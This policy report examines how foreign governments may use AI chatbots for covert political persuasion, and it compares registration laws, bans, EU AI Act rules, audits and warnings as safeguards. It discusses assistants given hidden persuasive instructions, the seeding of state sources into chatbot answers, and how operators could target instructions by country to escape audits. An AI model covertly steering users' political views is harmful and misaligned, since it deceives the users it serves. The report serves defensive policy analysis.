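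The filings vary in how much they reveal. The June 2026 filing describes a campaign against antisemitism, lists the payments as digital advertising, and never mentions chatbots. Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026) reports that the Justice Department plans to clarify how FARA's labels apply to digital media but has set no date for the final rule. A notice inside the text of every article would probably reach chatbots more reliably than one at the foot of the page.

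Enforcement of the Foreign Agents Registration Act has been weak. According to the law firm Saul Ewing's annual review, *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026), the attorney general disbanded the Foreign Influence Task Force in 2025 and limited criminal charges to conduct resembling traditional espionage. The Justice Department had told AJ+, an affiliate of Al Jazeera, to register, but according to FARA.us's *FARA Enforcement Update*, AJ+ did not register and the department did not sue. In September 2026 the department reminded the public of the penalties for failing to register. In *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026), the law firm Wiley says it thinks the reminder may signal more enforcement.

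The law's breadth makes selective enforcement a risk. Covington's *FARA* (2026) warns that the law, read literally, could require universities, think tanks and media organisations to register. In September 2025 a presidential memorandum directed enforcement towards non-governmental organisations and Americans with close foreign ties, according to FARA.us. A government could therefore use the label "foreign agent" against its domestic critics while ignoring actual foreign campaigns.

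Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme began in July 2025 and has two tiers (Home Office, *Foreign influence registration scheme*). Anyone whom a foreign power directs to carry out political influence activities in the UK must register. The UK government says people working for Russia or Iran must register a much wider range of activities and face up to five years in prison if they don't. DLA Piper (2026) reported that in March 2026 ministers were considering adding some Chinese state-owned entities to this stricter tier.

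The public register had only 11 entries on 5 March 2026, according to *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme*, a written answer to Parliament by the security minister, Dan Jarvis (2026). That could mean that few people do such work, that few have registered, or that the government has withheld some entries, as the scheme allows. The scheme makes foreign actors declare what they do, but Jarvis also told Parliament that it "does not regulate" their activity.

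The EU's political advertising regulation, which has applied in full since October 2025, requires a label naming the sponsor and bars sponsors from outside the EU in the three months before an election or referendum. A foreign government that needs advertisements to attract people to its chatbot would therefore lose reach when persuasion matters most. The regulation has had a serious drawback, because Google and Meta responded by ending all political advertising in the EU, which also affects domestic parties and charities.

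Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has also required developers to make clear that people are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. The requirement may help against automated accounts that pose as people, but covert operators have little reason to comply. It does not make an ordinary chatbot's arguments less persuasive, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's test of the EU's "AI generated" badge showed.

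### Bans and access limits

In March 2022 the EU banned the distribution of RT and Sputnik by cable, satellite, internet providers and video platforms. The ban lowers their reach, but there was little online reach to remove, because RT's websites and apps had reached only about 1% of internet users a month before the invasion of Ukraine.

The best evidence on opinion comes from *Censorship in Democracy* (2024), by Marcel Caesmann and colleagues, which compares Twitter users' posts before and after the ban. People who had interacted with the two outlets posted less pro-Russian material at first, but returned to their previous level within about two weeks. Other pro-Russian accounts seem to have become more active to fill the gap. The study measured what people wrote, so it can't show whether anyone's private opinions changed.

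The ban on RT and other Russian state outlets predates the public release of ChatGPT. It covers anyone who helps to broadcast the outlets' content, but doesn't say whether a chatbot's summary of an RT article counts. Chatbots cite Russian state media, so they can carry RT's reporting to people who cannot watch the channel.

Russia has retaliated against such measures. When the United States made RT's American operation register under FARA in 2017, Russia declared Voice of America and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty foreign agents within weeks. When the EU banned more Russian outlets in 2024, Russia blocked 81 European ones. Democracies lose more from this exchange if their broadcasters are the only source of independent news in the other country.

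Several governments restrict Chinese models. Australia and Taiwan, for example, barred DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025, mainly to protect data. These restrictions affect only officials, a tiny share of the population. Jamil Jaffer, on the FDD panel, argues for going further. He compares AI models with equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which American telecoms firms later had to remove from their networks. He argues that a firm can't remove an AI model from its systems in the same way, or undo the decisions it made with the model's help.

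Nobody has measured how far models such as DeepSeek alter decisions, and replacing cheap models costs money. Banning DeepSeek's app doesn't stop people from using the model, because anyone can download it and run it under another name. Banning the weights would be hard to enforce and would also prevent researchers from studying or correcting the model.

### Rules against manipulation

The AI Act has prohibited some forms of manipulation since February 2025. An AI system breaks the rule if it meets all of these conditions:

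- it uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- it aims to distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- it leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made;
- the decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The largest fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

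The rule could lower both the number of people who receive a manipulative message and its effect on them, but it has a high threshold. A chatbot that openly argues for a policy is not manipulative under the rule. An assistant with hidden instructions might well count as deceptive, but a regulator would still have to prove that somebody made a different decision and that significant harm was likely. That would be hard. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, the assistant moved support by about one percentage point, too little to distinguish reliably from no change even with 2,566 people and random assignment. A regulator would have neither a sample that large nor random assignment.

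The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) applies earlier, when a company is developing a model. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter lists harmful manipulation among four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. The definition covers attempts to distort the beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Most large American developers signed, but Meta refused.

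The safety chapter applies to the largest models, but a small, freely available one can be just as persuasive when a second model chooses its replies. The code probably would not apply to a government that ran such a system on its own computers. Nobody appears to have tested whether either rule has reduced persuasion.

### What AI companies can do

AI companies can refuse to help with political persuasion. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid political campaigning, lobbying and election interference, and Anthropic's forbid influence operations on behalf of governments. But a written policy does not guarantee that a model will refuse. When Chen, Kalla and Le asked leading models to argue for political positions, almost all of them complied.

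Companies also look for influence operations among their users, close the accounts and publish reports. Closing accounts lowers the share of people an operation reaches, though the first operations OpenAI reported had almost no audience. The reports are more useful as evidence of what governments are trying. For example, the Chinese operation revealed its plans to OpenAI when it asked ChatGPT to review its campaign in Japan.

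These measures should hinder Russia more than China. *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026) finds that Russian operators depend on tools available on the open market, whereas Chinese operators can use capable models made in China. But many of the Chinese models are free to download, so Russian operators who lose their ChatGPT accounts can switch to them. Hanhijärvi recommends combining new technical tools with conventional countermeasures.

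Some companies test how persuasive their models are before release. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks in its main safety framework, preferring to deal with it through usage rules and investigations. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework that September. Pre-release tests usually measure what happens once a conversation has started. Velez and colleagues argue that evaluations should also measure how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use, because their assistant fell short on that measure.

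The most direct measure against source seeding is to change which sources an assistant uses. Joseph Bodnar says the Pravda network's sites are easy to identify, and researchers have already catalogued them. On the FDD panel, Bodnar suggested ranking the sites lower and labelling them as state-affiliated. The moderator, Leah Siskind, opposed blocking them because she thought people should be able to read other points of view. Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that it regularly reviews cases where Claude has shown people low-quality sources and works to reduce their number.

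Some evidence supports this approach. Assistants differ widely in how they treat the same sources, as they did with the Israeli sites, so companies evidently have a choice. But this evidence only compares products, and nobody has shown that changing the ranking changes what people believe. Lists of known sites also go out of date quickly. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which Israel funds, published more than 100 articles in its first month, according to 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*.

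Jaffer warned that some people would see filtering as "gerrymandering the model" for political reasons, and expected the makers of Grok to refuse to do it. The objection is serious because somebody has to decide which outlets to filter. A rule based on state funding would cover the BBC World Service and Voice of America as well as RT. Editorial independence is a matter of judgment and can change. Voice of America's looks less certain after a year in which a political appointee unlawfully tried to fire its director. A label that states who funds an outlet and who appoints its managers would avoid some of these arguments.

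### Audits that repeat the same questions

Covert persuasion has to show in a chatbot's answers, so outsiders can look for it. Velez and colleagues propose that independent auditors give a chatbot the same prompts over time and check whether its answers have become more political. They think a general push to the left or right would be easier to detect than a push on one policy, since it would change answers on many subjects.

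Audits such as Ko's require a definition of a neutral answer. Repeating the questions over time also avoids this problem, because researchers only need to show that the answers changed. But this method cannot find a slant that was there from the beginning, as may be the case with models that companies build under Chinese rules.

The stealth assistant in the eight-week experiment mentioned universal basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. If an ordinary assistant would mention it in 0.5% of the same conversations, an auditor would need about 360 conversations before an assistant was altered in this way and 360 afterward for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the five cents per conversation that Chen and colleagues paid, each set of 360 would cost about $18 in computing. Writing realistic conversations and reading the answers would cost far more.

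The audit would need to be larger in practice, because auditors don't know in advance which subject to watch. They would also have to imitate ordinary use, since a hidden instruction may not show when someone asks about politics directly. An operator could limit the instruction to users in one country or of one language, so auditors would need accounts in the target country. Answers also vary by chance, as Mistral's did when the Global Disinformation Index repeated a question, so auditors should ask each question many times. They should also keep some questions secret so that a company can't prepare for them.

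Audits don't stop persuasion by themselves, but they make it riskier for a company that depends on its users' trust. They offer less protection against a modified copy of an open-weight model, because an auditor has to know that a service exists before testing it. They also wouldn't deter a government that doesn't care about being caught.

### Warnings and better sources

Warnings make a chatbot less persuasive to the people who receive them, and experiments support warnings better than any of the legal measures. A notice describing a chatbot's instructions cut the chatbot's persuasive effect by about half, and so did a general message about chatbots' motives.

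A law requiring the specific notice would work only if the persuader obeyed it. A school, a broadcaster or an AI company can deliver a general message without knowing who is behind a particular chatbot. But in the experiments, people saw the message just before the conversation. Nobody knows how much protection a lesson would give months later, and people soon ignore notices they see every day.

Warnings also work against true arguments, so an authoritarian government could use warnings about foreigners against democracies that broadcast abroad. Those democracies therefore have a reason to prefer warnings about hidden motives.

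Another option is to give assistants more reliable material to cite. Newspapers that block AI companies' software could give it access, free or for a fee. This would probably lower the share of answers that repeat a government's claims. Assistants already do better on subjects that reliable news organisations have covered, but no one has compared a chatbot's answers before and after giving it access to a newspaper's archive.

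Publishers have good reason to hesitate before giving chatbots access to their reporting, because few people click on the links in AI answers. Public broadcasters have less to lose, since most don't charge readers and want their reporting to spread. But access won't help on subjects that nobody has covered. Someone has to pay for that reporting, often in small languages, and Voice of America and the BBC World Service have been cutting it. New reporting costs more than a warning, but it also informs people who never use a chatbot.

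### Where the law separates advocacy from manipulation

American and British law mainly target hidden sponsorship. In the United States, a foreign government may pay for almost any political argument if its agents register and label the material. A separate law, Section 951, punishes people who act under a foreign government's direction without notifying the attorney general, and prosecutors generally use it for espionage-like conduct. The Justice Department's September 2026 statement lists undisclosed agents, false affiliations and covert funding among the practices it wants to stop.

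Britain's registration scheme exempts public communications if it is reasonably clear that they come from a foreign power, so RT would not have to register a programme broadcast under its own name. The National Security Act 2023 also created an offence of foreign interference, which can apply when someone acting for a foreign power misrepresents their identity or purpose in order to influence how people vote or take part in public life.

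The rules in the EU's AI Act depend on the technique and the harm, whoever the sponsor is. EU sanctions ban RT and Sputnik by name, even when the outlets are open about who they are.

| Case | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government's chatbot under its own name | Lawful; registration if agents in the country promote it | Lawful; usually no registration | Lawful, unless a sanctioned outlet runs it; limits on advertising it |
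| An assistant with secret instructions from a foreign government | Unlawful for an unregistered agent in the country | Probably foreign interference, if it aims to influence politics | Prohibited only if significant harm is likely |
| Seeded websites with a sponsor's notice | Lawful | Probably lawful, if the notice is clear | Probably lawful |
| A foreign company's model, slanted by its home country's rules | Generally lawful | Generally lawful | Generally lawful; the AI Act's duties still apply |

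This is a simplified reading, and courts have tested few of these cases. The law is strictest about secret instructions, which had little effect in the one field experiment. It is most permissive about slanted models and seeded websites, which can reach people who would never choose a foreign government's chatbot. Accuracy matters little to the law, which usually allows falsehoods from an open sponsor but may prohibit true arguments from a hidden one.

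A rule against hidden sponsors would also restrict democracies. Israel is the clearest current example of a government paying to influence chatbots' answers, and Radio Free Europe hid its CIA funding for years. Democracies that want other countries to accept the rule will have to label their own chatbots and websites. The strongest argument for an exception is that listeners in a dictatorship may be safer if a service hides its origin, but any government that runs covert campaigns could make a similar argument.

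### Ranking by evidence

The ranking below is based on how strong the evidence is that each safeguard reduces persuasion, or at least the step it is meant to act on, not on how much good it might do if it worked. Randomised experiments count most, then before-and-after studies and comparisons between products, then individual cases.

| Rank | Safeguard | What it lowers | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
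| 1 | Warnings about a chatbot's motives | Effect on a recipient | Several experiments, with cuts of roughly a quarter to a half |
| 2 | Better access to independent journalism | Share who receive the message | Assistants correct claims more often where good reporting exists |
| 3 | Ranking state sources lower or labelling them | Share who receive it; effect on a recipient | Assistants handle the same sources differently |
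| 4 | Repeated independent audits | Share who receive it, by deterrence | One-off audits find slant; nobody has shown that they deter it |
| 5 | Bans on outlets | Share reached | Posts became less pro-Russian for about two weeks |
| 6 | Registration of foreign agents | Effect on a recipient | Filings exposed a campaign, but some chatbots omitted its sponsor |
| 7 | Usage policies, safety tests and manipulation rules | Several terms | Models mostly complied with political requests; the rules are untested |
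| 8 | Notices that a chatbot is an AI system | Effect on a recipient | An experiment found no reduction |

The order of the middle rows is a matter of judgement. Audits would rank higher if a company changed its assistant after one, and opening an archive to a chatbot would be an easy way to test the second row.

A government would also have to consider how many people each safeguard covers. If 1% of a population had an overt conversation with a foreign chatbot, a warning that halved the effect would prevent a shift of about 0.1 points. An audit would matter more if a foreign state gained control of an assistant that half the population used, because very few people would otherwise know about the change.
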